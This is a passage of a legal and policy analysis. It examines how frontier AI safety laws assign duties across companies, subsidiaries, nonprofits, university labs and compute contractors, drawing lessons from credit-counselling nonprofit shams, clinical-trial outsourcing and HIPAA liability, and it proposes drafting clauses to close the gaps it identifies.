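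The appeal court reinstated the case in May 2005. In *Zimmerman v. Cambridge Credit Counseling Corp* (2005), Judge Howard read the exemption as requiring an organisation both to be tax-exempt and to actually operate as a nonprofit. If tax status were enough, the word "nonprofit" would add nothing. Congress had defined the Act's other exempt bodies, such as banks, by reference to other statutes, and could have done the same for nonprofits.

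The court also noted that the IRS grants tax-exempt status based on the applicant's own description. If exemption from the Act depended on that decision alone, the firms the Act was meant to control could easily escape it. The court answered the trial judge's worry by explaining that a finding that Cambridge was not really a nonprofit would not cancel its tax exemption, which only the IRS could do.

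The court defined a nonprofit mainly as an organisation that does not distribute profits to stockholders or others. The Zimmermans alleged that the Puccios had taken profits in the form of huge salaries, and the court held that this could be enough to show that Cambridge was not a nonprofit. It did not decide which side had the burden of proof. Judge Boudin recorded in a later case that the Zimmermans went on to win a judgment for a class of Cambridge's clients, which the appeal court upheld in 2010.

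### The conditions of section 501(q)

Lawsuits deal with one agency at a time, usually after it has harmed people. In the Pension Protection Act of 2006, Congress added section 501(q) to the tax code, which sets conditions that every tax-exempt counselling agency must meet. The table compares the main conditions, as listed in the IRS's *Credit counseling organizations* and another IRS guide, with the practices the subcommittee had described.

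| Condition | Earlier practice |
|---|---|
| Most board members represent the public, and at most 49 percent work for the agency or benefit from it | The Puccios were directors of Cambridge and owned the companies it paid |
| Fees are reasonable, and the agency waives them for people who cannot pay | AmeriDebt charged 3 percent of a client's debt |
| The agency serves people who cannot pay or do not want a plan | American Financial Solutions limited its online budgeting lessons to people who enrolled in a plan |
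| The agency neither pays nor receives referral fees for plans | Cambridge paid one of the Puccios' companies $750 for each referred client who enrolled |
| The agency owns no more than 35 percent of a company in counselling or a similar business | None of the three groups, since the people behind the agencies owned the companies |

The ownership condition would not have stopped Pukke, because he, not AmeriDebt, owned DebtWorks. The guides also list no limit on what an agency may pay an outside processor. The older tax rule against operating for private benefit still covers such payments, but the IRS has to judge them case by case.

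The conditions are still much better than a simple label. An honest agency can check in advance whether it meets them, which addresses much of the trial judge's worry about uncertainty. An agency that breaks them risks losing its tax exemption, and with it the exemption from the Credit Repair Organizations Act.

The IRS says that schools that merely include financial literacy in their curriculum don't have to meet the conditions. A college foundation with a $75 million counselling business would have much more trouble claiming its counselling was incidental.

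The IRS has also used its general powers against avoidance. *Determination Letter 1033042* (2010) revoked an agency's exemption partly because one of its substantial purposes was to avoid the Credit Repair Organizations Act. *Determination Letter 1203024* (2012) refused an exemption to a planned counselling service with close ties to for-profit mortgage and marketing businesses and too few members of the public on its board.

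### How far the comparison with research arms goes

Amerix's contracts show how a company can direct a nonprofit without owning it or appointing its board. If a company set an AI lab's training targets and deadlines and took most of its income in fees, a regulator could use similar contracts as evidence that the lab was the company's affiliate.

Amerix's use of colleges is also relevant to New York's exemption for accredited universities, because a company that cannot create a university can still offer money to an existing one. The counselling exemptions had no equivalent of New York's academic research condition. The North Seattle agency would have failed a comparable test, since selling debt plans by telephone is not teaching.

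In an AI partnership, however, the money usually flows the other way. Counselling clients paid the nonprofit, which paid the company, whereas a research arm takes money from a company and gives it a model or the knowledge needed to build one. The research arm may pay modest salaries, distribute no profit and publish its methods. It would then be a genuine nonprofit by the appeal court's definition, even if it had built the company's main product. A regulator would learn more from the terms on which the company gets the model than from the research arm's accounts.

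DebtWorks was for-profit, so the FTC could sue it for deception without showing that AmeriDebt was a sham. Under the state AI laws, even showing that a research arm was a front would not by itself make the laws apply to the company.

Counselling clients also knew they had lost money, and their complaints helped regulators build cases. People an unsafe model might harm usually have no dealings with the lab and no reason to complain before an accident.

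## Outsourced duties in drug trials and health records

Drug companies pay outside firms to run clinical trials, and hospitals pay outside firms to store and process patients' records. Most of these contractors, unlike the sham credit counsellors, offer real expertise or lower costs, so regulators allow the practice but decide in advance who is responsible for the contractor's work. In drug trials, a company can transfer a legal duty to its contractor in writing. In health privacy, Congress put some duties on both the client and the contractor.

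### The sponsor of a drug trial

A sponsor must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone tests an unapproved drug on people in the United States. The FDA's rules in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* define the sponsor as the person who "takes responsibility for and initiates" the trial. A sponsor can be a company, a university, a government agency or an individual, regardless of income.

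Under the definition, a sponsor also normally does not conduct the trial itself, so "initiates" in the drug rules clearly covers a client that leaves all the practical work to others. This helps interpret "initiated" in the state AI laws. A court would not have to read California's SB 53 the same way, but a regulator could cite the drug rules to support the broader reading.

The drug rules have no general exemption for universities, but they exempt some studies based on their purpose and risk. A study of a drug already on sale needs no application if the researchers do not intend it to support a new approved use or a significant change in labelling or advertising, and if it does not significantly increase the risk to patients. The researchers must still obtain consent and an ethics board's approval, and they may not promote the drug for the use they are studying. Company scientists and professors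 can use this exemption on the same terms. New York's exemption for universities, by contrast, has no condition about risk.

### Transferring duties in writing

A sponsor can transfer any or all of its duties to a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for others. The transfer must be in writing and list each duty, unless the sponsor is transferring all of them. Any duty not listed stays with the sponsor. The contractor must follow the rules for each duty it accepts, and the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. Under FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the sponsor's application to the agency must give the contractor's name and address, identify the study and list the duties transferred.

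Suppose a company plans to test a heart drug on 600 patients at 20 hospitals. Its contract with a research organisation lists three duties and does not mention safety reports.

| Duty | What it involves | In the contract? | Who answers to the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing investigators | Get each doctor's signed commitments, qualifications and financial interests before the doctor starts | Yes | The contractor |
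| Monitoring | Have a qualified person follow the progress of the trial | Yes | The contractor |
| Keeping drug records | Record each shipment, and normally keep the records until two years after approval | Yes | The contractor |
| Reporting safety problems | Evaluate evidence of harm and report it to the FDA | No | The company |

If the contractor lets a doctor join the trial without checking her qualifications, the FDA can act against the contractor directly. But if the contractor's monitor learns that several patients have fainted after taking the drug, the company has to evaluate the evidence and make any required report. The company therefore needs a contract clause that makes the contractor pass on such news quickly.

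The contract could also be unclear about who holds a duty. A sponsor that discovers a doctor breaking the rules must promptly correct the problem or stop sending that doctor the drug. The FDA could treat this as part of monitoring, which the contractor accepted, or as a separate duty that stayed with the sponsor. Because unlisted duties stay with the sponsor, poor drafting cannot leave a duty with nobody, which could happen under SB 53 in the split-compute example.

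The rule is less protective when the sponsor transfers all its duties. One sentence is enough to transfer them, and the rule does not require the contractor to have the money to pay for its mistakes. It also does not state whether the sponsor remains answerable for a transferred duty, although the wording suggests that the duty moves. Elaine Tseng, a lawyer at King & Spalding, told a conference that sponsors cannot escape potential liability by delegating, according to FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. She added that sponsors once used contractors mainly to monitor sites and recruit investigators but now tend to outsource almost the whole trial.

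### University doctors who start their own trials

A doctor who both initiates and conducts a trial is a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both roles. For example, a university oncologist who wants to test a leukaemia drug against another cancer must supervise the treatment and obtain her patients' consent, as any investigator would. She must also apply to the FDA, arrange for monitoring, evaluate and report safety problems, and keep the sponsor's records.

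The drug's manufacturer could supply the drug and pay for the nurses without becoming the sponsor. Under the FDA's definitions, the sponsor is not the "funding organization," according to University of Arizona guidance (2020). The manufacturer may gain a great deal if the trial succeeds, but the oncologist has the legal duties and probably far less administrative help.

If the manufacturer agrees, she can usually refer to its existing FDA application instead of supplying all the technical information about the drug. The FDA can also waive a requirement that is unnecessary or impossible to meet, if this does not put patients at significant and unreasonable risk. She could also transfer some duties to a contract research organisation if she could afford one.

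The sponsor-investigator rule applies only to individuals. If a university initiates a trial and its employees conduct it, the university is the sponsor and the employees are investigators. This arrangement is closer to a university lab's position under the state AI laws.

A professor who trains her own frontier model on donated computing is in much the same position as the oncologist, so the drug rules would not help a regulator impose duties on the donor. But they show that a regulator can apply a sponsor's duties to academics without stopping academic research, although a drug trial would cost a university much less than a frontier model.

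### The international guideline on overseeing contractors

Regulators and drug industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common standards for testing medicines. The FDA adopted the latest version of the ICH's clinical trial guideline, E6(R3), as guidance that does not bind the agency or the public (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA also said that the new version clarifies how sponsors and investigators may delegate work to service providers.

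Under the European Medicines Agency's edition of the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), a sponsor can transfer any of its activities but keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them. As in the US rules, the sponsor also keeps any activities it does not specifically transfer. It should check that a contractor is suitable, have access to the contractor's procedures and performance figures, and oversee important work that the contractor passes on to subcontractors.

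The guideline gives contractors duties too. They should report to the sponsor any incident that might affect patients' safety, so the heart drug company would hear about the fainting patients even if the list of transferred duties did not cover safety reports. They should also agree to let regulators inspect their records and premises. To limit the burden, the guideline lets a contractor rely on quality checks it already uses for other work, as long as they suit the trial.

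When a trial has several sponsors, they should agree in writing on who is responsible for what, and all of them are responsible for anything the agreement does not assign. This rule would be useful for partnerships like the one behind Stable Diffusion, whose members later described their roles differently. But it would bind only partners that counted as sponsors, so one that only paid for the computing might still avoid responsibility.

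### Where outsourcing has failed

A trial of the antibiotic Ketek shows how outsourcing can make responsibility unclear. In the early 2000s the drug company Aventis hired a contract research organisation, PPD, to help monitor the trial, which had more than 24,000 patients. A trial doctor in Alabama fabricated data and later went to prison. A former PPD employee told Congress in 2008 that she had seen signs of fraud at the clinic and that Aventis knew of the concerns. Aventis, which had submitted the trial's results to the FDA, maintained that it had not recognised the problems as fraud.

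The FDA sent a warning letter in 2007 to the successor company, Sanofi-Aventis, for failing to monitor the trial properly or correct the doctor's conduct. Outsourcing did not protect the company from the regulator, but the false data still reached the FDA. The person who saw the evidence worked for the contractor, while the company decided what to do about it.

It is hard to tell how common such failures are. The FDA Group, a consultancy that audits trials, says one perennial problem is sponsors trying to hand off oversight they are required to keep. This is weak evidence because the firm sells audits and gives no figures, but it is consistent with the Ketek case.

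Oversight also costs money. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals' *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026) predicts that sponsors will need more thorough records of their decisions, better planning, specialised staff and new technology, especially when they outsource. A large drug company can spread these costs over many trials, but a university may sponsor only a few.

Academic researchers complained strongly about the cost of complying with the EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials, which applied much the same requirements to universities as to drug companies. The European Commission accepted in 2012 that administrative costs for noncommercial sponsors had nearly doubled under the directive. It addressed the complaint by proposing lighter rules for trials that add little risk to normal treatment, whoever runs them, without giving universities a general exemption.

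### From contracts to direct liability in health privacy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects patients' records in the United States. Its rules originally applied only to health plans, most health care providers, and clearinghouses, which process medical claims. Contractors that handle records for these organizations, such as billing companies and data hosts, are called business associates. *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that a hospital had to get a business associate's written promise, by contract, to safeguard the records. HHS could act against the hospital, but the business associate was accountable only to the hospital.

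In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which promoted electronic health records and made business associates directly liable for some HIPAA requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013), the Act was meant to make business associates more accountable for how they use, disclose and secure patients' information. The growth in electronic records also meant that technology contractors held more data.

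HHS issued the detailed rule in January 2013 and gave contractors until 23 September to comply. The rule extended the duties to subcontractors, so a business associate could not weaken the protection by passing records on. Fines ranged from $100 to $50,000 per violation, up to $1.5 million a year for violations of the same provision, according to Health Data Management's *HHS Releases Final Omnibus HIPAA Rule*.

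Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019) points out that a firm becomes a business associate under HIPAA because of the work it does, even without a contract with its client. In a drug trial, a contractor has none of the sponsor's duties unless the sponsor transfers them in writing. A client that neglects the paperwork can therefore free its contractor from duties in a drug trial, but not under HIPAA.

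HHS lists ten grounds on which it can act against a business associate. They include:

- failing to meet the security requirements for electronic records
- failing to tell the client about a breach
- using or disclosing records improperly
- failing to deal with a subcontractor's known violations
- retaliating against anyone who files a complaint

HHS can enforce other duties only against the client. For example, patients can ask for copies of their records at a reasonable price. If a hospital hires a contractor to send the copies and the contractor charges too much, HHS can act only against the hospital.

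### A stolen phone in Philadelphia

The first settlement with a business associate involved a nonprofit, according to *Business Associates Beware* (Thompson, Williams and Greene, 2016). The nonprofit, Catholic Health Care Services of the Archdiocese of Philadelphia, provided management and computer services to six nursing homes. A thief took an employee's work phone, which had no password or encryption and held the records of 412 residents, including diagnoses and Social Security numbers.

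HHS found that the nonprofit had no risk analysis, no rules about taking such devices off its premises and no plan for security incidents. In June 2016 the nonprofit agreed to pay $650,000, or nearly $1,600 for each resident affected, and to correct its practices under two years of monitoring. HHS considered the nonprofit's services to elderly and disabled people and to people with HIV when it set the amount, but did not exempt the nonprofit from the rules.

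The nonprofit also owned the nursing homes at the time (Swanson, 2016, *Business Associate Settles Potential HIPAA Violations for $650,000*). Under the original rules, HHS would have had to act against the homes, and the homes would have had to enforce a contract against their own parent, which a subsidiary is unlikely to do. A research arm whose board a company appoints would be just as unlikely to sue the company for breaking a safety agreement. Contracts are therefore least useful when the client and the contractor belong to the same group.

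### Costs and remaining confusion

HHS estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 business associates would spend $21 million to $42 million to bring their agreements into line with the 2013 rule, or $84 each. It expected 200,000 to 400,000 of them to spend another $22.6 million to $113 million on security, an average of about $113 to $283 each. It could not put a value on the benefits to patients.

The estimates are low partly because HHS expected little to change. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it described direct liability for security as largely ministerial because contracts already required the same safeguards. The Philadelphia case casts doubt on this. The nonprofit's contracts should already have required it to protect the records, yet it lacked a basic risk analysis months after the 2013 deadline.

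Contractors complained more about uncertainty. Mondaq's *OCR Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates Under HIPAA* describes firms that tried to comply but had little idea whether HHS would pursue them or their clients. HHS did not publish its list of ten grounds for direct liability until 2019, ten years after Congress changed the law.

Direct liability has not prevented large breaches or settled every question of responsibility. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the US health system, and took data on about 190 million people. Many of its clients were responsible for notifying their patients, and doctors' groups asked HHS who should do it. HHS replied that clients could delegate the task to Change Healthcare and that each patient needed only one notice.

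### Three ways to divide duties for AI

Suppose a company hires a nonprofit institute to train a frontier model, and a thief steals an unencrypted laptop on which an institute engineer kept a copy of the weights. A safety law requiring developers to secure their models could assign responsibility in three ways.

| Approach | Who answers to the regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The client keeps every duty | The company | The institute risks only its contract |
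| The client can transfer duties in writing | The institute if the contract lists security, otherwise the company | The company can pass its duties to an institute that cannot pay a fine |
| The law binds both | The institute for its own security, and the company for its own security and its choice and supervision of the institute | Every contractor needs its own compliance work, and each side may rely on the other |

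Keeping the duty on the client is the simplest approach, and the EU AI Act's definition of a provider comes close to doing this. The client has the money and can choose another contractor. But it may not learn of a theft until the institute tells it, and an institute with no duties of its own has a reason to delay reporting bad news.

Transferring duties in writing makes it clear who is responsible, but in AI it needs safeguards against two problems that matter less in drug trials. If New York let companies transfer their duties and a company transferred them to an exempt university, nobody would have them. A contracted institute might also be in a lighter tier than its client because of its size. The drug rules avoid the second problem by making the contractor subject to the same regulatory action as the sponsor. An AI law could likewise make the institute meet the company's duties, although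 an institute with few assets might be unable to pay the company's fines.

The regulator would also have to know about the transfer. A drug sponsor files its application before the trial begins, so the FDA can see who has accepted each duty. California does not receive the contract for a training run and may not know the run is happening.

Binding both parties works best for duties that come with holding something dangerous. It is usually easier to establish who holds a copy of a model than who initiated its training. A security duty on every holder would cover the institute, its subcontractors, and testing firms like Irregular that receive models they did not train. Each holder could also be required to tell its client promptly about a theft or loss of control. The client would keep the duties that depend on seeing the whole project, such as assessing catastrophic risk and publishing a frontier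 AI framework.

This would cost AI contractors more than the few hundred dollars that HHS expected a typical business associate to spend on security, because protecting a frontier model from determined thieves is expensive. A university lab that borrowed a model's weights to study how it works might decide the project was no longer worth doing. The developer could instead let the lab run experiments on the developer's computers without giving it a copy, but the developer could then see what the researchers were doing and end their access.

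## One corporate group tested against four laws, and clauses that close the gaps

Suppose a software company with $8 billion in annual revenue wants a general-purpose model and divides the work among five organisations, including itself.

- The company pays for the project, approves the budget, and sells the finished model under its own brand in the United States and Europe. It spends $300 million a year on AI development.
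- Its research subsidiary, which it owns directly, designs the model, sets its size and deadline, and signs the contract for the training run. It spends another $900 million a year on AI and has no outside customers.
- A nonprofit collects and filters the training text. The company provides $48 million of the nonprofit's $60 million annual income, but the nonprofit's directors choose their own successors.
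- A lab at a private New York university with $3 billion in revenue devises a method for the last stage of training, on a $10 million grant from the company.
- A contractor rents the chips and runs the training from start to finish. Its revenue that year is $300 million, of which $220 million covers the computing for this model.

The training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the US threshold and 20 times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Only the subsidiary is the company's affiliate, because the company cannot appoint the directors of the other three.

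### Who owes which duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the rules have much in common but differ on what to govern and whom to bind. In the table, "heavy" duties are those of a large frontier developer or, in the EU, of the provider of a model with systemic risk. "Light" duties are a short report on each release and reports of serious incidents. The RAISE Act column describes the law that takes effect in January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act column describes the bill as introduced.

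| Organisation | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Possibly heavy | Possibly heavy | Possibly heavy | Heavy |
| Research subsidiary | Probably heavy | Probably heavy | Probably heavy | None |
| Nonprofit | None | None | None | None |
| University lab | None | None | None | None |
| Contractor | Light | Light | Light | None |

The uncertain answers depend mostly on the phrase "initiated the training of". The subsidiary did nearly everything a client can do short of running the chips, so a court would probably find that it initiated the training. The company's revenue would then put the subsidiary in the heavy tier. The argument for binding the company itself is weaker, because it only approved a budget. In New York, a regulator could also argue that the company, the subsidiary and the contractor acted in concert and so count as one person.

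If courts read "initiated" narrowly, the contractor would be the only company in this example that counts as a frontier developer under the US laws. In California and New York, the only public disclosure required for a group with $8 billion in sales would then be one page of basic facts, which the contractor would have to publish. Neither state could fine the contractor for failing to publish it.

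Under the FRONTIER Act, the subsidiary easily passes the spending test, with $2.7 billion over three years, but it has no outside sales. If "affiliate" covers only control through an intermediary, as the bill is literally worded, its parent's revenue doesn't count. The subsidiary would then stay in the lowest tier unless the money it receives from its parent counts as revenue.

The contractor could also move up a tier by winning more business. A second run of this size in the same year would raise its revenue to $520 million, enough for the heavy tier in California and New York. The federal bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" and does not subtract what a client reimburses, so the same $220 million could count for both the subsidiary and the contractor. Five such runs in three years would cost $1.1 billion, and the contractor would then need its own safety framework and annual audit for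 models its clients had designed.

The result is clearest under EU law. The company is the provider because it has the model developed and sells it under its own name. It could be fined up to $240 million (3 percent of its revenue). The Commission could not fine the contractor as a provider, even if the contractor's poor security had caused the problem.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows who would have the heavy duties after each change.

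| Changed fact | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably the subsidiary | Probably the subsidiary | The company |
| The nonprofit plans and trains the model on a company grant | Nobody | Nobody | Probably the nonprofit, if it supplies the model for sale in the EU |
| The group uses the model only in-house | Probably the subsidiary | Probably the subsidiary | The company, if the use is essential to its products |
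| The company gives the model to the nonprofit after training | The subsidiary, but perhaps not for this model | The subsidiary, but perhaps not for this model | Probably the company |

If the nonprofit only took over the contractor's job, it would also take over the light duties, and the subsidiary would still be the client. The outcome changes if the nonprofit also plans the model and the company only gives it a grant, because the company has then not clearly initiated anything. A $220 million cash grant would raise the nonprofit's income to $280 million, while free machine time would probably leave it at $60 million. In both cases the nonprofit would have only light duties, and the company could license the model and sell access to it without any duties under the three US texts, even though the money, customers and product would be the same as before.

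If the university lab had planned and trained the model instead, New York would exempt its academic research. California would count all of the university's revenue and impose the heavy duties on it.

If the subsidiary keeps the model in-house, it doesn't need a transparency report, but it still needs a framework and regular summaries of the risks of in-house use. The contractor might still have to publish a report, because it has given a client a finished model to use. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets a developer postpone publication when it supplies a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sends the report to the Commerce Department. California's law has no such provision, so a page on the contractor's website could be the only public record of a secret model.

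The laws also differ on theft. Suppose thieves copy the in-house model from the contractor's machines and nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so the contractor would have to report the theft within 72 hours, and so would the subsidiary if it initiated the training.

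In the last variation, the company gives the nonprofit all rights in the model, and the nonprofit offers it to the public for free. The nonprofit neither trained the model nor initiated its training, so it has no duties under the US texts. The subsidiary would normally have to publish a report when it handed the model over. After that, the subsidiary must report incidents involving "its" frontier models, and it could argue that this model is no longer one of them.

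Under the federal bill, a large developer would have to renew its registration when it transferred a model, so officials would at least learn of the gift. An emergency order against the developer would also bind its "successors and assigns", which probably includes the nonprofit. The government could therefore make the nonprofit shut the model down in a crisis but could not require it to report the incidents that led to the crisis.

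In the EU, the company would probably remain the provider, because giving away a model as part of its business can count as placing it on the market. If a regulator treated the nonprofit's release as the first one, there might be no provider, since a free release by a charity may not be commercial.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

These laws are uncertain partly because they start with a model and then regulate whoever trained it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, propose starting with the company instead in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate organisations that spend very large sums on AI research, and the rules would cover all their frontier AI work.

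They object to the existing approach mainly because they consider training compute a poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing more after the user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. If states answer differently, a model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly warns that developers could hide much of their work under rules that exclude repeated computation and abandoned versions. Suppose the invented contractor abandoned a first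 attempt after 1.2 × 10^26 operations and built the final model with 0.8 × 10^26. Whether any of the US texts applied would depend on whether the failed attempt counted.

Some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together, such as a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in one process can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes its procedures.

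Ball made much the same case alone in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He noted that developers update some models almost weekly, which makes "the model" an unstable thing to regulate, and that rules for companies could also cover models they never release. Under his own voluntary proposal, private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers, who would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. That protection would be a weak incentive for a nonprofit with few assets to lose in a lawsuit.

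The sample clause in the Carnegie paper covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The invented company and its subsidiary spend $1.2 billion a year together, but neither passes $1 billion alone, and the clause does not mention affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording only as an illustration, and they expect this objection. They answer that courts and regulators already know how to deal with companies that split themselves up. For example, courts can hold owners liable for a company they used as a sham, and banking regulators look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be obvious because few firms work at the frontier.

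This answer is convincing for the subsidiary, but less so for the nonprofit and the university lab, because most of these doctrines depend on shared ownership or management. A spending test helps with those two in another way, because money a company gives to a nonprofit for AI research is still money it has spent. A $220 million grant would therefore arguably count towards the company's total, and the company could have duties without anyone having to decide who initiated the training.

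The remaining problem is what those duties would cover. One duty the paper gives as an example is regular disclosure about models that the company "is training, storing, or deploying". If the nonprofit trains a model and keeps it on its own computers, the company does none of these things until it receives the model. To cover the training, the law would have to require the company to report on work it funds elsewhere.

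Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, whom a high spending threshold would miss. They think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. An advantage of their approach for research arms is that the nonprofit and the university lab would not need an exemption, because they would have no duties even if they trained a frontier model. The drawback is that the state would lose the incident reports it would get from them under SB 53.

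They also consider a hybrid, in which training one large model brings a developer's whole operation under the law. SB 53 already resembles this, because a large developer's framework must cover its internal governance as well as its models. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin praised the test as a way to spare smaller innovators. But the bill applies only to someone who trained a frontier model or initiated its training, so it does not solve the problem of the nonprofit that plans its own model.

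### The drafting choices compared

Legislators can close many of these gaps without replacing the model-based approach. Each choice below has a precedent in the earlier cases, but none of those cases tested it on AI developers.

| Drafting choice | Gap it closes | Cost to honest research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count decisive influence as well as formal control | A company directs a nonprofit through contracts or funding | A nonprofit with one main funder could face heavier duties | Amerix's contracts with credit counselling agencies it did not own |
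| Measure spending, including donated computing, as well as revenue | A rich lab has no sales | A lab that receives free machines could face heavier duties | Stability AI's gift of computing for Stable Diffusion |
| Require a research purpose as well as a protected status | A company uses an exempt body for commercial work | Researchers may not know in advance whether they qualify | Amerix's partnership with a college foundation |
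| Move or extend duties when a model changes hands | A company obtains a model from an exempt or small developer | Companies may demand more records, or pay less | New York's abandoned transfer clause |
| Bind the client and the contractor | Neither partner is clearly the developer, or the contractor is careless | Each lab needs its own compliance work | HIPAA, and the stolen phone in Philadelphia |
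| Cap fines instead of granting an exemption | An exempt body has no duty to disclose accidents | Small, if the cap is low | The University of California's waived nuclear fines |

**Control or decisive influence.** Ball has drafted a broader definition of control for a proposed federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It covers anyone with at least 25 percent of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or a "controlling influence". The invented company provides 80 percent of the nonprofit's income, so a regulator could argue that it has a controlling influence. The 25 percent rule is easier to apply but less precise. If votes follow shares, it would have made Microsoft an affiliate of OpenAI in October 2025, although Microsoft could not appoint any directors.

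Treating the nonprofit as an affiliate would help only if the nonprofit trained the model. Even then, the heavy duties would fall on an organisation with $60 million a year, while the company whose revenue triggered them would have none. A wider definition of affiliate therefore needs a second clause that makes the controlling company share the duties. To protect independent nonprofits, a safety law could borrow German copyright law's two conditions, decisive influence and preferential access, but it should make the company hand over its funding agreements.

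**Revenue or spending.** The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test, but the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would require only one. It would cover a frontier developer that, counting affiliates, had more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending in the previous year. Because it counts only AI-derived revenue, a university with a large hospital would not face heavy duties for training one model. The amendment would still need a rule for donated computing. Valuing donated computing at the market price, as the vetoed SB 1047 did, would close that gap, and a high threshold would still exclude most academic labs.

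A law can base an exemption on an organisation's status or its purpose. Status is easy to check, but a company can sometimes borrow it, as Amerix did when it worked through a college foundation. Purpose is harder to borrow but also harder to prove. The 2006 tax rules for credit counsellors suggest a compromise, which is to list conditions that an organisation can check for itself in advance. New York could keep its exemption for universities but require that the lab choose the research question and give no company exclusive or early access to the model. An independent nonprofit that met the same conditions could qualify too. The exemption would then exclude many sponsored projects, including some good science, but their sponsors can usually help with the paperwork.

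A better transfer clause than New York's old one would apply to anyone who offers the public a frontier model that someone else trained, whatever rights the seller kept. Lawmakers could limit it to companies that already pass the revenue or spending threshold, to protect start-ups that download open models. The clause should bind the new holder without releasing the old one. Otherwise a company could give a troublesome model to a small nonprofit that could not afford to carry out the duties that came with it.

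Ball's draft defines a developer as someone who determines a model's training objectives and "performs or directs" its training or release. "Performs or directs" is clearer than "initiated". The definition would cover the subsidiary, which chose the objectives and directed the run, but probably not the contractor, which followed instructions. The contractor would then have no duty to secure the weights on its own machines, so the law would need a separate rule for anyone who holds the weights.

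The FRONTIER Act's rule for subcontractors of licensed verifiers would be a suitable template. Applied to developers, it would bind the contractor for its part of the work without releasing the subsidiary from its obligations. For a university lab, the rule could reasonably cover only security and incident reports, since a full safety framework for one stage of someone else's model would be mostly paperwork.

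**Capped fines.** Under the federal bill, the fine for a report ten days late could equal the hypothetical university lab's whole $10 million grant. A cap would make that risk bearable. The nuclear cap would be zero for a lab working on a grant, so an AI law could set its cap at a small percentage of the project's budget instead. The cap should apply only to organisations whose earnings do not go to private owners, which would exclude the subsidiary and the contractor.

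Whoever enforces the law also needs power over nonprofits. Ball's draft relies on the Federal Trade Commission, which has no general power over genuine nonprofits. A nonprofit that spent more than $1 billion on AI research could therefore have duties that the Commission might be unable to enforce. Naming the attorney general as an additional enforcer would solve this.

### The hardest variation, tested again

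The most useful test of these clauses is the variation in which the nonprofit plans and trains the model on a company grant, because it left nobody with heavy duties in the United States. The improved transfer clause would bind the company as soon as it offered the model to the public, no matter who had planned the training. The nonprofit would have to secure its copy of the weights and report incidents, but its fines would be capped. The university lab would have duties only if it also held a copy.

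The company would still have no duties while the training was under way, unless it had enough influence over the nonprofit and early access to the model. The company might also never take the model. It could instead use the nonprofit's published methods to train a smaller model below the threshold, or hire the nonprofit's engineers. None of the clauses would cover either route, and it would be hard to write one that did without also covering ordinary scientific exchange.
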